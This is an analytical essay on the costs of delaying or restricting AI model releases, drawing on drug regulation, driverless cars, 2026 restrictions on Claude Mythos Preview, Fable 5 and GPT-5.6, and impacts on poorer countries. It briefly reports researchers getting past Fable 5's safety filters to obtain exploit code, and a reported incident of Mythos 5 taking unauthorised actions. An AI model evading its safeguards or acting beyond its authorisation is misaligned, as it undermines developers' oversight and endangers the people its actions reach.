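The data are also too thin to show much about rare disasters. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes alone. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* puts the distance needed for 99 percent confidence at 482 million kilometers without a fatal crash, and Waymo has driven about 437 million. The problem is much worse for rarer events. If a hidden fault caused one disaster every 1.6 billion kilometers, there would be a 76 percent chance that it hadn't caused any yet.

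Crash rates from ordinary days are also weak evidence about failures that affect many cars at once. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, while human drivers mostly make theirs separately. The three cars that entered the closure on Highway 101 may be a small example of such a shared failure.

### Why the victims of delay are hard to see

When an approved drug injures somebody, the victim or their family can testify, and reporters can trace the injury to a decision. Nobody can identify the people who die because a drug came late. Wardell, for example, could only estimate how many Americans died for lack of nitrazepam.

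They often don't know what they missed, either. Wardell surveyed doctors about drugs that were sold only in Britain. British doctors considered them important, but American doctors generally hadn't heard of them, and American patients are unlikely to have known more. Similarly, someone who dies of cancer in 2035 won't know that an AI model withheld in 2026 might have led to a treatment in time.

Officials are rarely blamed for a false alarm, such as wrongly holding back a drug. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency couldn't find one congressional hearing about its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising an approval had been so frequent that it hadn't tried to count them. An official who wanted to avoid criticism therefore had a reason not to approve a drug.

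Hidden victims can also lead to too little protection. Seidman notes that people spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life on making mines safer. The victims of a miss can be hidden too. A heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other, and if a model made fraud slightly easier for thousands of criminals, few of the people they cheated would ever hear of the model.

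The political bias Schmidt described may also be weaker for AI. The FDA earned nothing by approving a drug, whereas a developer that decides to release its own model gets the revenue. The developer therefore has a reason to speak for the hidden victims of a delay, and it has the money and information to do so. But it has the same reason to cite such victims whether or not they exist, and outsiders can seldom check. Neither Peltzman nor his critics could check which drugs, if any, had gone undeveloped because of the amendments.

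### How far the comparison with AI holds

A new drug may be the only treatment for a disease, but most AI users can choose among several good models. Even if every developer delayed its next model, people could keep using the current ones. The Stanford survey estimated American users' gain from generative AI at $183 billion a year. If the next generation would add 10 percent to that, an industry-wide delay of three months would cost those users about $4.6 billion. Losing AI altogether for three months would cost them ten times as much. As with the heart drugs, though, a few people may lose much more than the average because the alternatives don't work for them. A biologist, for example, may have a problem that only the withheld model can solve.

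Medical gains also have to wait for clinical trials. If researchers find a promising compound three months late and the trials take six years, the drug still reaches patients three months late. But if compounds have to queue, and no team could have started the trial for another six months anyway, patients lose nothing. Compounds also fail in trials. If only one in ten like this one works, the expected loss in the earlier example falls from 2,500 lives to 250. Large numbers of people can still die of ageing and disease during a long delay, but a short delay causes fewer deaths than the raw death toll suggests.

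Most of *D* comes from a small number of users, which makes partial release attractive. Wardell wanted the FDA to let selected doctors and hospitals use new drugs early if they could monitor the effects. A developer could likewise give the biology model to a few hundred vetted laboratories, as companies did with some models in 2026. The general public would lose *v*, but patients would still benefit from many of the discoveries. The risk would be smaller, but someone in a vetted laboratory could misuse the model.

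Kalra and Groves expected driverless cars to improve mainly by driving, so keeping them off the road also kept them from getting safer. An AI developer can keep testing and improving a model it has withheld, at least for dangers that its own staff can find, so it learns more during a delay than a car company would.

Unlike an outbreak, a false alarm is usually reversible, because the developer can release the model after finding it safe. The harm from the delay then stops growing, but releasing the model can't bring back the patients who died in the meantime.

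This also helps only if the delay ends, and somebody has to keep asking whether it should. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs. Some of its staff told Seidman that this was because one official, who had the power to block new drugs, thought there were already enough on the market.

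## Frontier models limited or withdrawn in 2026, and who lost by it

In 2026, developers and the US government restricted several frontier AI models, which gives more direct evidence of who loses from caution than analogies with medicines and driverless cars. Each time, the losses depended mainly on who kept access and what everyone else could use instead.

| Restriction | Dates in 2026 | Who had access | What everyone else could use |
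|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview | From April 7 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Older models and, from June 9, a filtered model of the same class |
| The US government restricts Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to July 1 | No customers at first; over 100 US organisations got Mythos 5 back from June 26 | Anthropic's other models and rivals' models |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | June 26 to about July 8 | A small group of partners | GPT-5.5 and, from July 1, Fable 5 |

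### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It therefore gave the model to selected defenders first, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, all American. They are Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business; Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, which make chips or network equipment; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model.

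On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, reportedly including Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group hadn't represented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. Many organisations in those industries therefore waited at least eight weeks longer for access than Apple or Microsoft.

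Those left out still got some of the benefit. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and when a partner repairs an operating system or a browser, everybody who installs the update is safer. A hospital outside the programme would gain from those updates, but nobody would have used Mythos Preview to check booking software the hospital had written itself.

The hospital's loss depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models it could already buy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

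Epoch AI couldn't establish a similar lead in *finding* flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations in May were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but the partners were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had already used several other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and reported four that weren't real.

A defender mainly needs to find flaws, which older models could already do well. An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Mythos Preview had its clearest lead at this step. Limiting access therefore probably held back attackers more than it hurt the defenders who were left out. Those defenders still missed out on a model that would have saved their staff a lot of checking, because it was better at judging which flaws were serious and reported fewer false ones.

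Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations. Together that is about 0.2 percent of its annualized revenue in June, which was $47 billion according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. It also gave up nine weeks of wider sales, and nobody outside the company knows their value.

Nobody knows whether the restriction was a false alarm. Epoch AI thinks if such models were widely available, software makers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The partners' repairs made any later release less dangerous, so a harmless release in the summer wouldn't show that an open release in April would have been safe.

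### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that pass risky questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

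The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's filters. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

If that is right, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers and looks like a false alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the behaviour normal for any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so withdrawing them hurts defenders as well as attackers.

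The government may have had other evidence. Its order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A minor gap in the filters also doesn't prove that the models were otherwise safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. That is a different danger from the one the government seems to have had in mind.

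American organisations got access back first. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting when the government lifted the controls on June 30. They may not have lost much, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Those presumably included Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI considers only modestly weaker than Mythos 5.

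Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter that stopped Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so programmers were still somewhat worse off after the withdrawal ended.

### A ceiling on what consumers lost

At the Stanford survey's estimate of $183 billion a year for all AI tools together, losing every tool for 19 days would have cost American users

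$183 billion × 19 / 365 ≈ $9.5 billion

Their actual loss must have been far smaller, because they lost only one model, which had been on sale for three days, and could still use the others. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 was available only to paid subscribers and business customers. Anthropic said it was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure presumably includes many who could use it only through another company's product.

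Card records studied by Egan and colleagues suggest that roughly 5 percent of American users, or about 6 million people, pay for AI themselves. If all of them had subscribed to Claude, and Fable 5 had been worth $50 a month more to each than the next best model, they would have lost about $190 million, or 2 percent of the ceiling. The $50 is invented, but the true loss could easily be lower because it is very generous to assume that every paying user chose Claude.

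The $9.5 billion isn't a ceiling on everyone's losses, because it leaves out three groups:

- Business customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue. A company that had just rebuilt a product around Fable 5 had to change it back, and might have had to test it again.
- Users outside the United States lost the same model for the same 19 days, but the survey covers only Americans.
- Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws. If an attacker used a flaw that Fable 5 would have found in those weeks, the victims might be people who had never heard of the model.

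The loss to security teams could be the largest, though older models could have found many of the same flaws.

Anthropic's own loss has a similar upper limit. Its revenue of $47 billion a year comes to about $2.4 billion over 19 days, but most of its models stayed on sale. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that it also offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic just 8 percent of its revenue over those days, it lost as much as the 6 million consumers in the example, before subtracting what it saved on computing. So it is not clear that American consumers lost more than Anthropic did. The argument that outsiders bore most of the losses depends on the harm to businesses, foreign users and security work, which nobody has measured.

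Shareholders risked more from a delayed or less valuable public offering than from a few weeks of lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the order. The revenue forecast for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion a year, but the estimated chance that Anthropic would go public by then fell from about 88 to 78 percent. A pessimistic estimate of the company's value after the offering fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the order seems to have done its owners little lasting harm. They still face the risk of another order, which Anthropic mentions in its prospectus, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue,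 customer relationships* (2026).

Rivals can gain when a developer has to withdraw a model. Amazon, whose researchers found the gap in the filters, owns part of Anthropic but also sells competing models. A company in that position could gain from a false alarm that costs everyone else money, though Amazon's researchers may simply have been worried by what they found.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limit. About twelve days later, the government cleared a general release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

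OpenAI lost some early sales, and its customers could carry on with GPT-5.5. But from June 26 to July 1, the public couldn't use the newest model from either OpenAI or Anthropic. When restrictions overlap like this, customers can't avoid the loss by switching between the two companies, and more of it shifts from developers to users. This was still far from an industry-wide delay, because the older models and Google's remained available.

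The government published no test results that would show whether this was a false alarm. It may have found nothing wrong, or OpenAI may have fixed a real problem during the twelve days.

OpenAI had agreed to the request, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this turned a supposedly voluntary system into a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Developers may now hold models back without being asked, and no list of government restrictions would include those delays.

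### Anthropic's own pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the methods it uses to make models behave as intended. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

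Anthropic will probably bear most of the cost of the release pause, because its customers can buy a rival's new model if they need something better. Three days after the announcement, its shares were trading 47 percent above their November offering price. This suggests that investors don't expect a heavy loss, but the evidence is weak because share prices move for many reasons.

The training delay may have even less effect on the public. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Rivals are still training their models, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. If useful capabilities also arrive three days late, and the next generation of models would add 10 percent to what American users gain from AI, those users lose about $150 million. They also get only about three more days to prepare for the dangers.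 Anthropic hasn't trained the model yet, so nobody can know whether training it on schedule would have been safe.

### Who gets access first

The first users of a partial release gain an advantage, and in 2026 some of them had business ties to the developer. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, and Google, which sells it computing power, were among the first Glasswing partners. When access is limited to such companies, they get a larger share of the early gains than they would from a general release.

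Limiting a model to selected partners can also hurt the partners' competitors. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of one kind of security testing in under three weeks. A smaller security company without access could lose customers to these partners. Much of that loss would be a gain to the partners, so it would add little to the total cost to society, but the smaller company would still bear it.

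Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. Even if that means only 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing in June were about one in a thousand. Since October, security professionals whom Anthropic didn't invite have at least been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

When a government helps to choose the first users, access can depend on nationality or political favour. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give a new model to only one political party before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the government hasn't published its rules. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it isn't clear whether those rules prevent developers from sharing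 models with foreign governments.

Filters distribute losses differently, because they depend on what people ask rather than who they are. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology, which it later narrowed. The company said waiting for a better filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Releasing it earlier meant that biologists with harmless questions got answers from a weaker model, while novelists and accountants lost almost nothing.

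## What poorer countries gain from release and lose by delay

Suppose a shopkeeper in Nairobi pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 a month to her. Apart from any sales tax, the $20 goes to a foreign developer and its suppliers, and other governments collect any tax on their profits. The $30 of value above the price stays in her shop. A country can therefore gain from AI without owning any of the industry, as long as its people can use the tools.

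The profits from AI go to very few countries. Most of the leading listed AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a broad assessment of AI in low- and middle-income countries. Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, but the largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is a low-income country. Kenyans who labelled training data for frontier models earned as little as $1.32 to $2 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

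In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in April (Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026)). AI is only part of the reason. War in the Middle East has also raised energy prices and hurt countries that import fuel.

The boom also harms some people who never use AI. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said AI's demand for energy was pushing up the prices of fuel, fertilizer and food (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*). A farmer in a poorer country who pays more for fertilizer bears much the same kind of externality as the Ohio households with higher electricity bills, but has less money to cover the increase.

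### Adoption by country income

The World Bank's figures for ChatGPT show how unevenly use has spread.

| Country income group | Share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

These figures are 20 months old and leave out other chatbots, so use is probably higher now in every group. They also understate the gap between whole populations, because a smaller share of people in poor countries is online. If a quarter of a low-income country's people use the internet, 0.7 percent of those users is fewer than two in every thousand people in the country. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are still offline (World Bank, *Small AI, Big Impact*, 2026).

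More than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries. Rates of use there are low, but these countries have 6.8 billion people. Nearly all of these users must live in middle-income countries, since low-income countries account for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use.

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries looks much smaller among businesses. The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and found that about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 workers used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But none of the six is a low-income country, and the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of all workers are self-employed.

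### The case for small AI

Five American companies expect to spend about $775 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Poorer countries can't compete with that, and the World Bank advises nearly all of them not to try. It recommends that they start with existing tools and adapt them to local languages, laws and needs. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) gives similar advice, because many of these governments are already heavily in debt.

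Much of the World Bank's optimism rests on "small AI". This can mean a model with far fewer parameters (the internal values that store what it has learned) than a frontier model, or a tool built for one narrow task. Both must work where electricity, internet connections and devices are scarce. For example, Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. Other tools let people use a basic phone to reach a large model in a distant data center by text or voice call.

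Some of the gains come from AI that predicts things rather than generating text. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped farmers decide what to plant and how much to invest. Some saved as much as $560, though the average farmer saved less.

Most of the barriers that keep poorer countries from benefiting from AI existed before it. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68 percent lack a consistent internet connection. Nearly nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds can't read a simple text, so a text chatbot is of little use to them. Major language models also lack adequate coverage of more than 2,000 African languages, according to China Daily's *AI impacts on developing nations gauged* (2026).

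Imported tools can fail even where there is electricity and an internet connection. One tool that screened for an eye disease caused by diabetes rejected more than 20 percent of the photographs nurses took, because lighting conditions in the clinics differed from those in its training images. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

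Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs at risk from AI. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. The foreword to its report gives looser figures, under a tenth and over a third, but the ratio is similar. AI could assist workers in another 16.2 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 18.7 percent in high-income countries.

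This protection comes from the kind of work people do. A chatbot can't harvest cassava, so it doesn't replace the people who do or make them much faster. The jobs that are exposed to AI tend to be good ones, such as call-center and office work. On one large freelancing website, the number of jobs going to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, though the World Bank considers the wider evidence on outsourcing mixed.

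The World Bank says AI could let developing countries spread expertise as far in a decade as they might otherwise in a century. The growth estimates are much more modest. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies. After ten years, developing economies would be about 8 percent larger than without AI, a gain of roughly two years of ordinary growth, while advanced economies would be about 26 percent larger.

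### Where the World Bank, the IMF and the UN differ

All three institutions expect rich countries to gain more unless poorer ones get better infrastructure and skills. Georgieva (2026) writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that advanced economies are three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries. In July, a United Nations panel of 40 experts warned in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that countries won't share the benefits equitably unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and governance, and cooperate internationally (Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*).

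Georgieva estimates that 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Her figure is not directly comparable with the World Bank's 4.5 percent, because it covers every country and includes jobs that AI would improve. She has called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami," but she also writes that there is no apparent impact on the job market so far.

*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. They think better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of a similar productivity gap to slower adoption. The two results are compatible, because poorer countries would still have fewer jobs AI can help with even if they adopted it faster.

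The institutions also worry about different dangers. Georgieva warns that a crash in AI shares could spread losses around the world, including to countries that gained little from the boom. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to let rich countries worry about AI dooming humanity, although a catastrophe could reach poorer countries too.

### What happened when schools and clinics used AI

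*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the best field evidence, a randomized trial that Google and Fab AI, an education organization, ran in Sierra Leone. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools. Half of the classes used Google's Gemini tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, with two students sharing each device. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

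Classes with the tutor gained 0.26 standard deviations more on an independently designed test, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The researchers equate this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students gain about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

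Students who started ahead gained more, with the benefit rising by 0.195 for each standard deviation in starting level. If that pattern holds across the class, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, and a student who started one above gained about 0.45.

The trial also provided support that most schools in Sierra Leone would have to arrange themselves. Every school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems, and teachers planned each lesson around the tutor. The researchers attribute the result to the whole package. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can help in a well-supported classroom, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a government made Gemini available without that support.

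Rori, a cheaper tutor in Ghana, needs much less support. It teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. According to the World Bank, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year of extra learning for about $5 per student.

There is less evidence on health. In a randomized trial across 40 facilities in Kenya, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. In Bangladesh, AI imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for a diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 percent. Both results are encouraging, but screening saves sight only if treatment follows, and extra visits help only if the clinic has staff and medicine.

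World Bank researchers looked at 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 57 had tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and just 17 measured a causal effect on health, quality of care or efficiency. Estimates of how many people in poor countries would die because a model was delayed are therefore mostly guesses.

The people who gain within a country may not be those most in need. An AI business adviser on WhatsApp in Kenya helped only the small firms that were already doing well, much as Gemini helped the stronger students most. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, likewise expect highly skilled workers to benefit disproportionately from AI.

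### What a delay at the frontier would cost

Poorer countries have fewer doctors and teachers per person, so a tool that does part of their work can be worth more there. A chatbot's medical advice may save someone in a rich city a call to a nurse, but it may be the only advice available in a village that has no nurse.

That is a good argument against taking AI away from poorer countries, but delaying a new model deprives people only of its advantage over the models they already have. Suppose 300 of a country's 1,000 clinics have electricity and an internet connection. With the current model, nurses in each connected clinic catch 40 cases of disease a month that they would otherwise miss. A new model would raise this to 44.

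| What arrives three months late | Extra cases missed |
|---|---|
| The new model | 3,600 |
| The new model, if the current one doesn't work in the local language | 39,600 |
| Power and internet for the other 700 clinics, which would use the current model | 84,000 |

In the top row, the delay does much less harm than slow progress on electricity and the internet. The middle row best supports the claim that delay hurts poorer countries most, because the new model is the first one the nurses can use. If it is delayed, they lose the tool's whole value, while English speakers, who already had a good model, would lose only the small improvement.

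The evidence so far mostly fits the top row. Governments in poorer countries mainly buy AI that makes predictions, which doesn't require the newest language model, and small firms mostly use chatbots to find information, write and translate. In a trial in Sierra Leone, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. If students learned 20 percent more per lesson with the newer model (an invented figure), withholding it until after the trial would have reduced their gain of 0.26 standard deviations by about 0.016.

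Open models further reduce what poorer countries lose by delay. Anyone can download and adapt models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and developers in Latin America and Southeast Asia have built regional models that can do better in local languages than the largest global ones. No American company can withdraw a copy that is already on a computer in Accra, and people don't need an invitation to use it, as they did with Mythos Preview.

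This substitute may get worse, however. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. If open models fall further behind, developers in poorer countries will depend more on closed ones. Delaying a new open model could also hurt poorer countries more than delaying a closed one, because local developers couldn't build on it in the meantime. But releasing a dangerous open model is harder to undo than releasing a dangerous closed one.

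Delaying a frontier model can also affect poorer countries later, even if nobody there would have used the model itself. Developers usually make small models by adapting larger ones, and the price of older models has been falling, so a three-month delay today could make next year's cheap tool three months late. A clinic that gets electricity only in 2029 would lose nothing, because the cheap tool would be available by then.

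A delay to all of AI would be much more serious. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, starting the extra growth three months late would leave output about 0.6 percent lower in advanced economies and 0.2 percent lower in developing ones. Rich countries would also lose more in dollars. But if losing 1 percent of income is equally bad for everyone, developing countries would bear about 60 percent of the harm, because they have nearly five times as many people.

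Poorer countries would probably lose little if one developer delayed a release by a few months. A trial could test this by giving the newest model to half of a group of connected clinics or classrooms and its predecessor to the other half. The Sierra Leone trial can't test it, because every class with Gemini switched models at the same time. A short delay would matter little if the newer model did only slightly better, but the loss could be large if it did much better in local languages or with weaker students.

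Researchers also need to compare the benefits of better models and better infrastructure. They could give some villages a new model on their existing devices, and give others an older model with reliable power and internet. If the second group gained far more, infrastructure would be the main constraint, and delays in releasing frontier models would matter less.

Developers already have some of the missing evidence in their usage records, which would show how quickly people in each country move to a new model and how many stay on older ones. Tests in languages such as Hausa could show how long a small open model takes to match today's frontier models. If that takes six months, a frontier delay will soon reach the clinics that are already connected, but if it takes five years, few of them will notice a three-month delay.

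## How exposed poorer countries are to a missed danger

A few months' delay in releasing a model would probably do most poorer countries little harm, but a missed danger could harm them a great deal. How much depends on how likely the danger is to reach a country, how much damage it does there, and how long the country takes to recover.

Suppose that after a miss, the danger reaches a country with probability *q*. Income there falls by a fraction *d* and climbs back in a straight line over *r* years. The country's expected loss, as a fraction of one year's income, is

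*q* × *d* × *r* / 2

In an invented example, a rich country has a 60 percent chance of being hit by a danger that would cut its income by 5 percent, followed by a steady two-year recovery. Its expected loss is 3 percent of a year's income. A poorer country has a 40 percent chance of being hit, but its income would fall by 8 percent and take six years to recover, so its expected loss is 9.6 percent. The danger is less likely to reach the poorer country, but its expected loss is about three times as large relative to its income. This calculation leaves out deaths, which an economic recovery can't reverse.

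The pattern differs from one kind of danger to another, and so does the quality of the evidence.

| Kind of miss | Most likely to be hit | Worst damage | Slowest recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted epidemic | Countries with many travellers, at first | Poorer countries | Poorer countries | Inferred from COVID-19, whose deaths are partly measured and partly estimated |
| Large cyberattacks | Connected, mostly rich countries | Connected countries without backups | Countries with few specialists | Defences partly measured; losses are conjecture |
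| Loss of control, short of extinction | Countries where AI runs important systems | Unknown | Unknown | Conjecture |
| Extinction | Everyone | Everyone | No recovery | Conjecture |

### An epidemic, judged by COVID-19

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, adds that it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hinder attackers. So nobody knows how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is, but COVID-19 gives some idea of who would suffer most.

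Reported COVID-19 deaths are a misleading measure of how exposed poorer countries are. The first two columns of figures below show yearly deaths per 100,000 people aged 60 and over in 2020 and 2021. They come from World Health Organization (WHO) data analysed in *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults* (Wong, Brooks and colleagues, 2023). The last column is for the median country in each group.

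| Country income group | Reported COVID-19 deaths | Estimated excess deaths | Older adults fully vaccinated by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 183 | 308 | 90% |
| Upper-middle | 89 | 423 | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 24 | 1,039 | 73% |
| Low | 1 | 752 | 33% |

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal times. They include people who died of COVID-19 without a test and people who died because they couldn't get other treatment. Low-income countries recorded 859 COVID-19 deaths among over-60s in the reports that gave ages, while the WHO estimated about 520,000 excess deaths. Older people in lower-middle-income countries had more than three times the excess death rate of those in rich countries, even though rich countries had the worst pandemic by reported deaths.

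Young populations also make total deaths misleading. Suppose a quarter of a rich country's people are over 60, but only a twentieth of a poor country's are. A virus kills only people over 60, 1 percent of them in the rich country and 2 percent in the poor one. The rich country loses 0.25 percent of its population and the poor country 0.1 percent, although an older person in the poor country is twice as likely to die. A virus made with AI might kill young people too. If it killed people of every age at those same rates, the poor country would lose 2 percent of its population and the rich country 1 percent.

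The excess deaths in the table are partly guesswork. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022) had monthly national death records for only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region. Where records were missing, they used factors such as test results, lockdowns and whether the country was high-income to predict deaths. The low-income figure is therefore largely an extrapolation from countries that keep better records. The lower-middle-income figure depends heavily on India, which had an estimated 4.7 million of the world's 14.8 million excess deaths. The estimate for India uses records from 17 of its 36 states and territories, and the true number could be from 3.3 to 6.5 million.

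Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, avoided most of this guesswork by limiting his sample to 32 countries with good weekly records. After adjusting for age, he found that richer countries generally had fewer excess deaths, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between excess deaths and income per person. A value of −1 would mean that every richer country had fewer excess deaths than every poorer one. But few poor countries keep such records, so his sample shows little about them. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools 20 studies of 79 countries, reports that crude excess mortality was nearly twice as high in middle-income countries as in high-income ones.

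The evidence that middle-income countries suffered more than rich ones is fairly strong, but the evidence that the poorest countries did is weaker. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that total deaths were 8 percent above normal in the African region, compared with 17 percent in Europe and 22 percent in the Americas.

Geography also mattered because it affected whether the virus arrived. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compares 193 countries and territories after adjusting for age. Islands averaged 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Five places that set out to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal. A poor island might protect itself from a future virus in the same way, unless an attacker released it in many places at once.

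Recovery depended partly on vaccines. The first effective ones arrived in December 2020, but global supply didn't meet countries' needs until late 2021. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that 70 percent of the excess deaths over the two years came in 2021, so countries that had to wait for doses were waiting during the deadlier of the two years. A year after supply had caught up, the median low-income country had still fully vaccinated only a third of its older people, which Wong and colleagues attribute partly to limited capacity to deliver vaccines quickly. They couldn't test how many lives faster vaccination would have saved, because their estimates of deaths stopped in 2021.

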